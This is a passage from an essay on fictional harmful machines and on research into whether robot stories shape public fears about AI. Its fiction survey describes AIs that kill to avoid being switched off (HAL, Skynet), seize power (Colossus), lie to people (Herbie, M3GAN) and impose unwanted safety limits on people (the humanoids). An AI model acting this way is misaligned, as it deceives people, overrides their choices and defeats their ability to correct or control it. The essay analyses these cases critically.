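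His other main example was "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs about a talisman that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The wish, like the request to Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, did not rule out a terrible way of granting it. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time should give it the purpose they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

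Wiener says that these tales assume magic is literal-minded. That is true of the broom but doubtful for the paw, because in Jacobs's story a holy man enchanted it to show that people who interfere with fate will be sorry. Wiener also lists a plainly hostile genie from the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. If the paw was literal-minded, a more careful wish might have saved the son, but a hostile paw would have looked for another loophole.

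### Machines that know and go ahead

More precise instructions also fail when a machine understands people's objections and overrides them. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all work, then forbid driving, sharp tools and anything else that might cause an injury. When people remain unhappy, the humanoids operate on their brains. Their inventor, Sledge, had wanted to prevent war. He spends the story trying to undo his mistake, but the humanoids eventually operate on his brain too.

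The humanoids resemble Bensinger's genie more than the broom. They could be called ignorant, since they seem to have no idea what freedom is worth to anyone, but they notice misery well enough to treat it and have heard every protest. Unlike the genie, they are indifferent only to the loss of freedom and give physical safety enormous weight.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has conflicting duties. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) summarises them as protecting the crew, making the mission succeed and, above all, keeping its purpose secret from the crew. HAL kills four of the five astronauts after lip-reading a conversation in which two of them discuss disconnecting it. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, so it plainly understands what it is doing. The film does not settle whether HAL kills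 for the mission or to stay switched on. To find out, an investigator would want to rerun the scene with a crew that could not disconnect it.

The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) controls America's nuclear missiles. It demands a connection to its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then announces that it will end war by ruling the world. Its makers wanted it to be able to kill millions, but they did not want it to give them orders. Colossus knows that its missiles kill, and it intends the deaths to force people to obey. But it would have no reason to fire if everybody obeyed, so it is not malicious in the sense used here.

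*M3GAN*, released in American cinemas in January 2023, sets the same kind of plot in the home. An engineer at a toy company tells a robot doll to protect her orphaned niece from physical and emotional harm. The doll kills a neighbour's dog that has bitten the girl, then kills the neighbour, and lies about it. By the end it is also fighting to keep the girl for itself, which makes it harder to describe as merely following instructions.

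### Asimov and the Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they put handles on knives. He called people's fear of such robots the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, and in his stories this fear leads the public to keep robots off the Earth. The name is a little unfair to Shelley, whose creature is gentle at first and becomes malicious because its maker abandons it and strangers drive it away. It then kills to make its maker suffer.

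Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. The researcher Kanta Dihal points out in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that the laws are a storytelling device, and that there would be no story if they worked perfectly.

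In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot endangers two men without knowing it. The men, who are on Mercury, send the robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, but don't mention that they will die without it. They give the order casually, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its instinct to protect itself because it is expensive. The second law, to obey orders, and the third, to protect itself, therefore balance at a certain distance from the pool, and Speedy circles there. Finally, one of the men walks out into the lethal heat where Speedy can see him. The first law, to keep humans from harm, then takes over, and Speedy rescues him once it recognizes the danger.

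The mind-reading robot Herbie in "Liar!" (1941) knows more and causes more harm. It counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear, including that a colleague loves them, and they are hurt more when they discover the lies. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world's economy quietly make a few opponents lose their jobs because humanity will be safer under the machines' management. The film *I, Robot* (2004) turns similar reasoning into an armed takeover by robots. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) suggests why film-makers might avoid Asimov's quieter ending, since a benevolent machine that makes everything work leaves little to watch.

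### The machines that want people dead

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In the play, a company makes workers out of artificial flesh and sells them as labourers and, later, soldiers. One of its scientists secretly makes some of them more like people. The robots revolt and kill every human being except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Their leader says he wants to be a master of people. They could have freed themselves from work without exterminating humanity, so the harm seems to have become an aim. The makers wanted cheap labour, but they helped make the massacre possible by selling robots as soldiers.

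AM, in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), is the clearest case of malice. America, Russia and China build computers to run a world war, and the computers join together to form AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years because it hates humanity for giving it a mind and no freedom to use it. The five cannot threaten AM and have nothing it needs, so its behavior is like that of the malicious robot in the second garden. When four of them escape by dying, AM changes the fifth into a creature that cannot kill itself.

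The plot of *The Terminator* (1984) gives weaker support for calling Skynet malicious, though people often group it with AM. Skynet is an American defence computer that starts a nuclear war because it sees all people as a threat. In the 1991 sequel, it attacks when its operators try to switch it off. It intends billions of deaths as a means of survival, and neither film shows that it would want them if nobody could harm it. Boyd points out that audiences mostly remember a killer with Arnold Schwarzenegger's face. The killer's relentless pursuit looks like hatred of its victim, whatever Skynet was trying to achieve.

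The two latest *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025) have a similar villain in the Entity, a cyberweapon that escapes control and tries to start a nuclear war while it shelters in a bunker. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* describes it as having a master plan and little else. The films give too little reason for the plan to tell whether the Entity belongs with Skynet or with AM.

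In *Companion* (2025), a man plots to have a wealthy acquaintance killed so that he can take the money. He alters the settings of his robot girlfriend, Iris, so that she will kill the acquaintance when he attacks her. Iris, who believes she is human, understands that she is killing in self-defence but is ignorant of the plot.

### Which combinations do writers favour?

| Work | What the machine understands about the harm | What its makers or owners wanted |
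|---|---|---|
| "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the golem that floods a house | Nothing | A servant |
| *WarGames* | How to win, but not that the war is real | A computer to fight a nuclear war |
| "With Folded Hands" | People are miserable, which it treats as an illness | Peace and safety |
| *2001* | The crew will die | A successful secret mission |
| *Colossus* | Its missiles kill, which makes people obey | A deterrent |
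| *M3GAN* | It is killing people who upset a child | A protective toy |
| *R.U.R.* | It is exterminating humanity | Cheap workers |
| *The Terminator* | It is killing people, to survive | A defence system |
| *Mission: Impossible* | It will kill nearly everyone, for unclear reasons | A cyberweapon |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Its victims suffer, which it enjoys | A computer to run a war |
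| *Companion* | She is killing, but she doesn't know whose plan it serves | A murder |

The works on this list were chosen for their fame, so they are not a random sample. Still, the right-hand column is fairly uniform. In five of the works, the makers wanted a machine that could do enormous harm, but in all five it ends up threatening its own side. *Companion* is the only work in which somebody wants the harm that actually happens. The most common combination is a machine that understands what it is doing and makers who did not want it to do that.

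Robot stories seldom feature dull programs like Robodebt's, or weapons that work as intended and kill the people their owners wanted dead. They also seldom feature tools that understand little and belong to people who mean harm, although this describes much real AI crime. In *Mercy* (2026), which comes closer, a detective has ninety minutes to convince an AI judge that he did not kill his wife, or he will be executed. The judge knows that a death sentence kills but may not know whether the man is guilty, and the danger comes from people who let it act on a belief that could be false.

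### What the surveys count

The best-known survey, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), covers more works but is about themes rather than motives. Cave and Dihal examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
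| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Cave and Dihal argue that control links each hope to its fear. Of the four fears, only uprising requires machines to turn on people; the other three could come true even if machines did exactly what people asked. *Colossus* is a story about dominance and uprising, while "With Folded Hands" begins with ease and ends in obsolescence without a revolt. The survey includes non-fiction, so it cannot show how many stories have hostile machines. *Scary Robots*, a later study of public opinion, describes the four pairs of hopes and fears as an account of English-language Western narratives, so they may fit other traditions less well.

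Film enthusiasts have tried to count AI villains. Stat Significant trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. It classed the AI characters as villainous about half the time, a share that has stayed steady for seventy years. In Boyd's table of 157 films, people avert a threat from AI in 81, the machines win in 20, and the other 56 have no such threat. That would mean 64 per cent of the films contain a threat from AI, but Boyd's text elsewhere gives the number of films as 61, so the figure is only a rough guide. Stat Significant counts villainous characters, while Boyd counts any serious threat, even from a computer without malice like the one in *WarGames*.

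Academic studies of film make similar distinctions. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) divides the machines in 113 films by whether they are individuals or systems and whether they act for or against humanity. This separates a killer doll from a computer that governs, but "against humanity" could cover both a machine that hates people and one that rules them for their own good. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) describes a book by Nadine Hammele that sorts films by plot. AI is evil in stories about a threat, good in stories about liberation and mixed in stories about relationships, so the type of story a writer chooses largely determines the machine's character.

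Sermanet and colleagues came closest to counting motives when they had a language model recall important decisions by robots and AI systems in science fiction and popular science books, and give reasons for the bad ones. Across 13,058 moments from 783 works, the model attributed 14.8 per cent to misinterpreted instructions, 14.6 per cent to a calculation that harm would serve the greater good, 11.9 per cent to conflicting goals and 5.1 per cent to self-preservation. The first three add up to 41 per cent, which suggests that well-meant reasoning gone wrong is common in fiction, even if the films people remember best are about revolt.

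The model worked from memory, however, and it is unreliable about motives in particular. Sermanet and colleagues admit that it got Skynet wrong. It described Skynet as attacking humanity to preserve life on the planet and "not driven by malice", but in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. Such mistakes hardly matter for testing how AI models handle moral dilemmas, which was the researchers' purpose, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know why fictional machines do harm.

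### Why a villain needs motives

Writers use so many scheming machines partly for practical reasons. Most plots depend on conflict, as Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies* observes, and a hero needs somebody to argue with and outwit. Sci-fi Interfaces adds that a machine with roughly human abilities is easy to write because it is another human with one or two differences. A program that does only one thing takes more explaining and may contribute little to the plot. A superintelligent machine is also hard to write, because it should foresee everything the heroes do. Writers get around this problem by making it less clever than it should be, like Skynet, or so new that it still has weaknesses, like Colossus.

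If a writer gives a machine no motives, audiences may find it boring, as they may with the Entity. Ignorant machines work better when the drama comes from another character. Audiences don't wonder about the broom's motives, because the story is about a boy who has started something he can't stop.

A writer who gives a machine desires can make harming people one of them. The film scholar Paula Murphy told Culture Matters that all the AI characters in her book are autonomous individuals with their own desires, ambitions and moral codes. She studied more than fifty films, and in *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, published in The Conversation, she finds that the fear of rebellion has hardly changed, although its setting has moved from the Cold War and the space race to video games and the internet. Her choice of films probably contributes to this result, because she looked at machines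 with human-level minds, and only a machine with something like a will can rebel.

Isabella Hermann, in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2023), argues that critics should read such characters as metaphors for the human condition and for political problems rather than as predictions. Science fiction tells dramas for a human audience, so its machines have to resemble people. Vicsek and Pinter note in *Envisioning AI futures* (2026) that she also criticises the plot in which AI turns on humanity, because it distracts people from the risks of present-day AI. Heffernan, in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), criticises literal readings more harshly and traces the idea of AI as a threat to human existence back to fiction.

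Hermann's argument works very well for *R.U.R.* The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and Čapek's robots have the grievances of an exploited class, so the play is not a sensible source on software. AM is also more useful as a picture of human hatred than as a forecast, since Ellison never explains how a war computer could come to hate anyone. But artificial intelligence can be read as a metaphor for almost anything. Elephant in the Lab's *AI, science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* quotes the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who thinks that the artificial intelligence people fear is science itself.

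The argument is weaker where the plot depends on the instructions a machine was given. Speedy runs in circles and the humanoids operate on people's brains because of how their rules are worded and weighted. A reader can treat the humanoids as a metaphor for an overprotective state and still notice that Sledge left something out of the directive. Wiener read the old tales in much the same way. He could see, without believing in a magic paw, that the wish for £200 did not include the son's safety.

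## Do robot stories change what the public believes about AI risk?

Wiener could learn from the old tales without believing them, but people who have watched many films about killer machines might come to believe that real machines will turn on them. Paul Scharre, an American specialist in autonomous weapons (weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves), noticed how often the Terminator came up in debates about them. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him asking whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. That question can't be tested directly, so researchers have looked for the films' influence in other ways.

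### How a story could change a belief

The oldest explanation is cultivation, a theory George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s to account for the effects of television. It holds that people who spend years with a medium gradually come to see the world as that medium portrays it. Later researchers argued that particular genres matter more than total viewing, so someone who watches a lot of science fiction might come to expect machines to rebel. To show this, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and find that the viewing came before the belief.

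In 2017 the political scientists Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave proposed a second mechanism, which they call "synthetic experience". A film gives viewers something like the experience of an event they have never lived through, and they may later draw on it as they would on a real memory. Someone who has watched Skynet launch its missiles, for example, may judge real AI partly as if they had lived through a machine takeover. Evidence for this would have to show that people change their judgement of real machines even though they know the story is invented, and that the change lasts. It would also have to show that a dry summary of the same plot has less effect, because otherwise viewers may be responding to the idea in the plot rather than to the experience of watching it.

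A story can also supply an example that comes to mind easily. People tend to rely on such examples when they judge how likely something is, and a famous film is easier to recall than a report on software testing. The effect on their judgment should appear within minutes and then fade. Researchers could test this by reminding some randomly chosen people of a film, asking everyone about AI straight away, and asking again some weeks later.

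All three mechanisms could operate at once, and with any of them, we would expect keen viewers of robot films to worry more about robots than other people do. A single survey that finds this pattern therefore cannot show which of the mechanisms, if any, are responsible.

### What experiments have found

The best-known experiment concerns autonomous weapons. Supporters of these weapons had accused campaigners who call them "killer robots" of borrowing from films to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this complaint in 2013 with a YouGov survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some participants read about "killer robots" and others read a more neutral description. Half gave their opinion of the weapons after saying which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, and the other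 half gave it before.

Carpenter and Young report on the political science site Good Authority that neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People opposed the weapons about as much under either name, and thinking about films first did not make them more hostile. In an earlier analysis, Carpenter had also found that support for a ban did not depend on whether the question used the campaign's real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

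Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen many science-fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This link was stronger among those who answered the film questions first, but only for the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong. However, they randomized the wording and order of the questions, not how many films people had seen, so the link between viewing and opposition is only an association.

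The extra effect of the reminder on fans comes from a random comparison, but probably one involving few people. If devoted fans were a tenth of the sample, for example, about 50 fans would have got the reminder and 50 would not. With opinion split evenly, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more between the two groups about a third of the time. The finding needs a larger sample of fans before it can count as strong evidence.

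Young and Carpenter infer that most Americans dislike these weapons for reasons that have little to do with films, and few of their participants mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. This is plausible, since people also object that such weapons may hit the wrong target, that nobody could be held responsible, and that letting a machine decide to kill offends human dignity. But the experiment tested only the effect of a reminder. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19 per cent of Americans said they had seen none of several well-known AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If most people have been familiar with the image for years, one more mention may change nothing, even if the films did much to create the original fear.

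In a later American experiment, James Bingaman, Paul Brewer and colleagues gave participants in a national online survey a text that presented AI as a source of social progress, a text that presented it as a Pandora's box of dangers, both texts or neither. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, helpful robots or menacing film machines such as Skynet, or no picture. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the pictures had an effect only in combination with the texts. Support for AI was highest among people who read about progress and saw friendly robots, and lowest among those who read about dangers and saw menacing ones.

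This result suggests that a picture of Skynet is not enough to frighten people by itself, but a newspaper that illustrates a report on AI with a still from *The Terminator* may alarm its readers more than the report alone would. Like Young and Carpenter, though, the researchers measured opinions in the same questionnaire that presented the text and pictures, so neither experiment can show whether an effect would last a week.

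Other researchers have had people read or watch a whole story before judging a robot, on the theory that a story helps people make sense of an unfamiliar machine. In a field experiment published in 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel had about 75 people meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a science-fiction story, some an information leaflet and some nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. The experiment involved only one story and one short meeting, and people may find a robot less eerie without thinking it less likely to hurt them. Still, it shows that science fiction can make people more accepting of a machine as well as less.

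A study of 128 engineering students, in which fiction seemed to cause alarm, is much weaker evidence. The students watched science-fiction films and read an article about people and robots, and nearly half then called a technological takeover realistic. Pintér (2026) points out in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the English-language research, that the study does not show what the students thought beforehand. Nearly half might have given the same answer without seeing any films.

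### Frightened viewers and enthusiastic ones

Surveys cover many more people and a lifetime of viewing, but they show only correlations. The clearest link between science fiction and fear comes from a 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults, in which Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee asked how often people watched science fiction and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. Frequent viewers reported more fear, even after Liang and Lee controlled for factors such as age and education. The relationship was moderate. About 26 per cent of all participants reported a medium or high level of fear.

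Brewer and colleagues surveyed a national panel of Americans twice in 2020 and found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change in support for AI. Their design is better evidence than a single survey because it shows whether the same people changed their minds. According to Pintér, viewers who also followed technology news became more supportive, while viewers who often talked about technology with other people became less so. Brewer and colleagues had expected the increase among news followers because the news was mostly favourable. In the coverage they examined, 55 per cent of items presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a Pandora's box. Favourable news may help viewers to see a friendly film robot as a forecast and a hostile one as entertainment.

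Some surveys find that people who watch science fiction are more enthusiastic about technology than other people. Brewer and Cuddy's *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* reports a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults about two technologies that are still imaginary. One was copying human minds into computers, and the other was terraforming, which means altering other planets to make them habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of copying minds, although *Black Mirror* has shown copied minds as prisoners and torture victims. The study scored viewing from 0 to 3 and support from 0 to 4, and each step up in viewing went with about 0.27 more support. If that estimate uses the original units of both scales, the most frequent viewers would score about 0.8 higher than the least frequent, other things being equal.

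That is a considerable difference, but viewing did not directly predict support for terraforming. Support was instead linked to how deeply people said they became absorbed in the stories. How much film and television people watched overall was unrelated to any of their answers, which fits the version of cultivation theory about genres better than the original version.

Gene editing offers a parallel. In a national survey reported in *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues found that people who paid more attention to science fiction saw both more risk and more benefit in editing human genes. Science fiction may lead people to take a technology more seriously without making them favor or oppose it, or people who already take technology seriously may be more likely to enjoy science fiction.

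For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues ran focus groups and an online survey to find out whether entertainment is a major influence on how Americans see AI. When asked to describe AI in one word, 11 per cent of participants named or alluded to a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Most participants thought that the films and games they were asked about portrayed AI both positively and negatively, and 57 per cent chose *Black Mirror* as the most realistic portrayal.

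The survey also found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI. Films could explain this by teaching people what AI is like. But somebody who already believes computers will one day have feelings may also find a film about a lonely robot more convincing. *Black Mirror* might have seemed realistic because it confirmed what its viewers already thought about technology companies.

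The UK survey *Scary Robots*, by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, measured reactions to eight common stories about AI, based on four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had drawn from fiction and non-fiction. Only two, the hopes for an easier life and a longer life, caused more excitement than concern. The other two hopes, that AI might satisfy people's desires and give them power over others, caused more concern than excitement, although neither requires a machine that disobeys. The survey shows which ideas worry people, but not whether stories caused that worry.

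These results are mixed, and Pintér reaches the same conclusion about the research as a whole. He finds that science fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for thinking about AI, and that its effects depend on the news they see, the conversations they have, and their age and culture. He also finds few experiments and no long-term studies, the kind most needed to test cultivation theory. Nobody has shown that Hollywood has taught the public to fear AI, as is commonly claimed, though this may be true of some viewers.

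### Do fearful people choose frightening films?

The association that Liang and Lee found could arise even if films had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 400 people in a town of 1,000 are uneasy about technology, and that half of them watch a lot of robot films because the subject already interests them. Of the other 600, only a quarter watch as many. Of the town's 350 frequent viewers, 200 are uneasy, or 57 per cent. Of the remaining 650 people, 200 are uneasy, or 31 per cent. A survey of the town would therefore find a gap of 26 percentage points between the two groups.

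People's choice of what to watch can also hide a real effect of films. If people who love gadgets watch most of the science fiction and the films make them slightly more nervous, they may still end up calmer than people who never watch any. This could explain why viewers in several surveys are more supportive of new technology. *Walking in the uncanny valley*, a study of how people react to robots, suggests that those who like robots seek them out. The study was not about films in particular, but the same habit would lead enthusiasts to watch more films about robots.

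Controlling for age, sex and education removes only part of this problem, because two people of the same age and schooling can differ greatly in how anxious they are. A panel like the one Brewer and colleagues used does better, since it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones. It can still mislead if something else happens to one group between the two rounds, such as a worrying conversation at work that makes someone both more likely to see a robot film and more pessimistic about AI.

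In Young and Carpenter's survey, people who had seen frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than people who had seen hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This difference is also hard to interpret, because each series may have persuaded its viewers, or pessimists may simply prefer *The Terminator*. If both series do influence their audiences, in opposite directions, the average effect of all science fiction could be near zero even though individual films have large effects.

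### Bad futures are easier to picture

Interviews can reveal an influence that a question about support or fear would miss. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22, before chatbots became widely used, and 30 in 2024–25. None of the students studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected.

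The students described bad futures vividly, often with the help of films. One pictured everything in flames and people at war with robots, and said this probably came from a film whose title he couldn't remember. Another said only "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film title as shorthand in this way, relying on the interviewer to know what they meant. The students described good futures briefly and vaguely, mentioning better healthcare or safer streets, and few films came to mind. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap.

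The students mostly did not expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might occur. This fits what Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger found in Britain in 2008, when 20 focus groups discussed stem cells, modified crops and nanotechnology. People brought up science fiction often but tended to use it jokingly, critically or as a quick illustration. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, by blaming it for public worries they would otherwise have to answer.

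The interviews are good evidence that people take images from films, even if they do not care for the genre, but weaker evidence that their pessimism comes from films too. The interviewers asked for a very negative future to which robots and AI had contributed, and a war with robots is a reasonable answer. The utopias may have been vague simply because people can describe a burning city more easily than a well-run hospital, with or without robots, rather than because there are few hopeful films. Asking people to describe good and bad futures for a subject with few famous films, such as pensions, would help to show how much of this difference in detail comes from science fiction.

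### Have real machines overtaken the films?

Before chatbots, films rivalled the news as a source of information about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Asked where they had learned about AI, 45 per cent mentioned social media, 42 per cent television reports, 40 per cent films or television shows, and only 13 per cent their own use of products that contain AI. One American respondent wondered whether anybody else watched science fiction, since "It ALWAYS ends badly".

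Most fears in the same survey were less dramatic. More than half of people expected AI to destroy jobs, about half expected less privacy, and 46 per cent thought personal relationships would weaken. When participants described their feelings in their own words, the share who expressed worry ranged from 9 per cent in India to 33 per cent in Canada. American films reach audiences in all eight countries, so the films alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Differences in jobs, news and experience with technology are at least as likely to matter. Online surveys in India and Nigeria also skew more towards richer, urban people than those in Canada do.

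Americans have since become more worried. In Pew Research Center polls, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. Over the same years, people began to use chatbots at work and to read about them often. New films came out too, but the famous killer machines of fiction changed far less than people's experience of real machines. AI itself and the news about it therefore probably explain more of the increase than fiction does.

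Experience with the technology can also reassure people. The University of Delaware reports that 63 per cent of Americans who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa in 2020 supported developing AI, against 51 per cent of those who did not. As with films, supporters may have been more willing to buy the product in the first place. An earlier study by Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues offers some evidence that contact matters too. They interviewed people who met a real robot in the street, and found that the interviewees' expectations and fears from films adjusted to what the robot could actually do.

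None of these figures was collected after the break-ins of 2026, so they cannot show whether real agents have replaced Skynet in people's minds. The break-ins do offer new real examples of harmful AI. Even in 2019, one Brazilian participant in Kelley and colleagues' survey was thinking of the Boeing 737 MAX rather than a film, because the plane's software had helped cause two crashes. A poll could track any change by asking people every few months to name the first harmful AI system that comes to mind, before mentioning any films or incidents.

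Such a poll might well find a mixture. Carpenter and Young noticed that newspapers illustrated articles about a possible treaty on autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator. If editors also use such pictures with reports of AI agents that break into companies, readers will see a real event paired with a fictional motive. Bingaman's experiment suggests that this combination would have more effect than the picture alone. Films could then keep shaping how people understand AI long after the news had become their main source of information about it.

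### Does fiction make people expect malice?

In the debate over harmful machines, what people fear matters more than how much they fear it. Someone who fears a machine that doesn't know it is causing harm will want better testing, while someone who fears a machine that is indifferent to harm will want to change what it gives weight to. Someone who expects malice may look for signs of hatred and trust a machine that shows none, even though an indifferent machine would show none either. Films may teach audiences to expect malice, since their best-remembered machines seem to want people dead.

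Neither the studies described here nor the other audience studies in Pintér's review have measured this. Their questions let people with different expectations give the same answer.

| Study | What it measured | Who could give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | Opposition to autonomous weapons | Someone who expects a revolt and someone who expects a misidentified target |
| Liang and Lee | Fear of autonomous robots and AI | Someone afraid of a cruel robot and someone afraid of a faulty one |
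| Brewer and colleagues | Support for AI, and whether people see it as a Pandora's box | Someone who expects hostile machines and someone who expects machines out of control |
| Kelley and colleagues | Worry, in people's own words | Someone who expects machines to take over and someone who expects to lose a job |

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. In the survey, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic specialists in AI each saw 15 statements about AI's future, drawn from a list of 71, and rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was. The list includes "AI considers humans as a threat", which is Skynet's reason for attacking. But a machine that sees people as a threat may harm them only to protect itself, so even someone who rates the statement very likely need not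 expect malice. The survey also compares specialists with the public, while a test of fiction's influence would have to compare people who had met different stories.

The students in Budapest show why nobody should assume they know how robot stories affect beliefs about AI risk. Their bad futures included uprisings and machine dictatorships, but also a world in which people had become useless. One student illustrated that fear with *WALL-E*, an animated film in which machines do everything for people who have become idle. The film may have made the fear easier to express, but it hardly taught her that machines are cruel. People who expect only a milder version of *The Terminator* could mean a malicious machine that kills fewer people or a machine that kills by mistake, so an interviewer would have to ask which they mean.

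Kelley and colleagues' coders sorted people's written answers into 92 categories, including one for AI taking over. Without running a new survey, researchers could reread the answers and note whether each one describes a machine that makes mistakes, one that disregards people or one that wants to hurt them. A Brazilian participant feared that an AI would become too autonomous "and turn against us", which sounds like hostility. A French participant thought AI dangerous in the wrong hands because it has no conscience, which sounds more like indifference. Many answers would be too short to classify, and the exercise would show what people expected in 2019 but not why they expected it.

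Finding out whether stories are the cause would take an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign 1,600 adults to read one of four stories of equal length. In three of them a machine kills the same number of people, but in one it does not know what it is doing, in another it knows and does not care, and in the third it wants people to die. The fourth story is about a shipwreck and has no machine. The machines would have to talk in the same way, since otherwise the researchers might mistake the effect of a villain's chilling voice for the effect of its motive.

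Every participant would then read the same short news report about an AI agent that manages electricity and has cut off power to a hospital. They would divide 100 points among four explanations according to how likely they found each: the agent did not know the hospital would lose power, it knew but did not take this into account, it wanted to hurt the patients, or somebody had told it to cut the power. A month later, they would judge a different incident without being reminded of the story.

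Suppose that people who read about the shipwreck gave the malicious explanation 20 points on average, and people who read about the malicious machine gave it 25. If individual answers typically varied by about 25 points around the average, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points with 400 people in each group, so a gap of 5 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Even if a third of the participants dropped out before the second round, the standard error would rise only to about 2.2, and a lasting effect of the same size would probably still be detectable.

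The pattern of results would matter more than any one number. If all three machine stories made people more worried but left the division of points unchanged, fiction would be spreading fear without changing beliefs about motives. If only the malicious story moved points towards malice, and the effect had gone after a month, the story would have served as a ready example. A lasting effect would fit synthetic experience better, particularly if a plain plot summary did not produce it.

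Even this experiment would measure only the effect of one more story on adults who grew up with many. To test cultivation, researchers would have to start with children who have seen few robot films, record what they watch over several years, and ask them at intervals why a machine might hurt someone. They would also need to record what the children hear about real AI, since children may now hear about it before they see *The Terminator*.

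## How have robot stories affected experts and governments?

For about twenty years, people who think AI could kill everyone have explained their concern by contrasting it with the killer robots that audiences know from films. Children who grow up with real AI will probably hear researchers warn about it, and many of these warnings begin by dismissing those films.

### Malice or competence

Yudkowsky (2006) gave the contrast its best-known wording in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. He drafted the paper in August 2006, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in a book on global catastrophes.

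In October 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from the public on Reddit. One came from a teacher whose classes on AI always led to "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher thought that the media exaggerated the danger and that the real trouble would come from complicated software behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints Hawking's reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He added that a superintelligent machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals conflicted with their own.

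Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute used almost the same words in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a list of misconceptions from about 2016. The list finds three of them in headlines about the rise of robots, namely that machines will be dangerous because they become conscious, because they turn evil, or because they have robot bodies. It answers that a driverless car does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, that a heat-seeking missile pursues a goal without any sense of purpose, and that a superintelligent machine would need only an internet connection to cause trouble.

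By disowning the films, researchers could hope for a more serious hearing. Eden complained in 2016 that critics often attacked film plots instead of the arguments, and that some even attributed those plots to authors who had rejected them. An American think tank had called Hawking and Elon Musk "fear-mongering luddites". Disowning the films also let researchers direct attention away from consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure, and towards a machine's goals, which engineers can work on.

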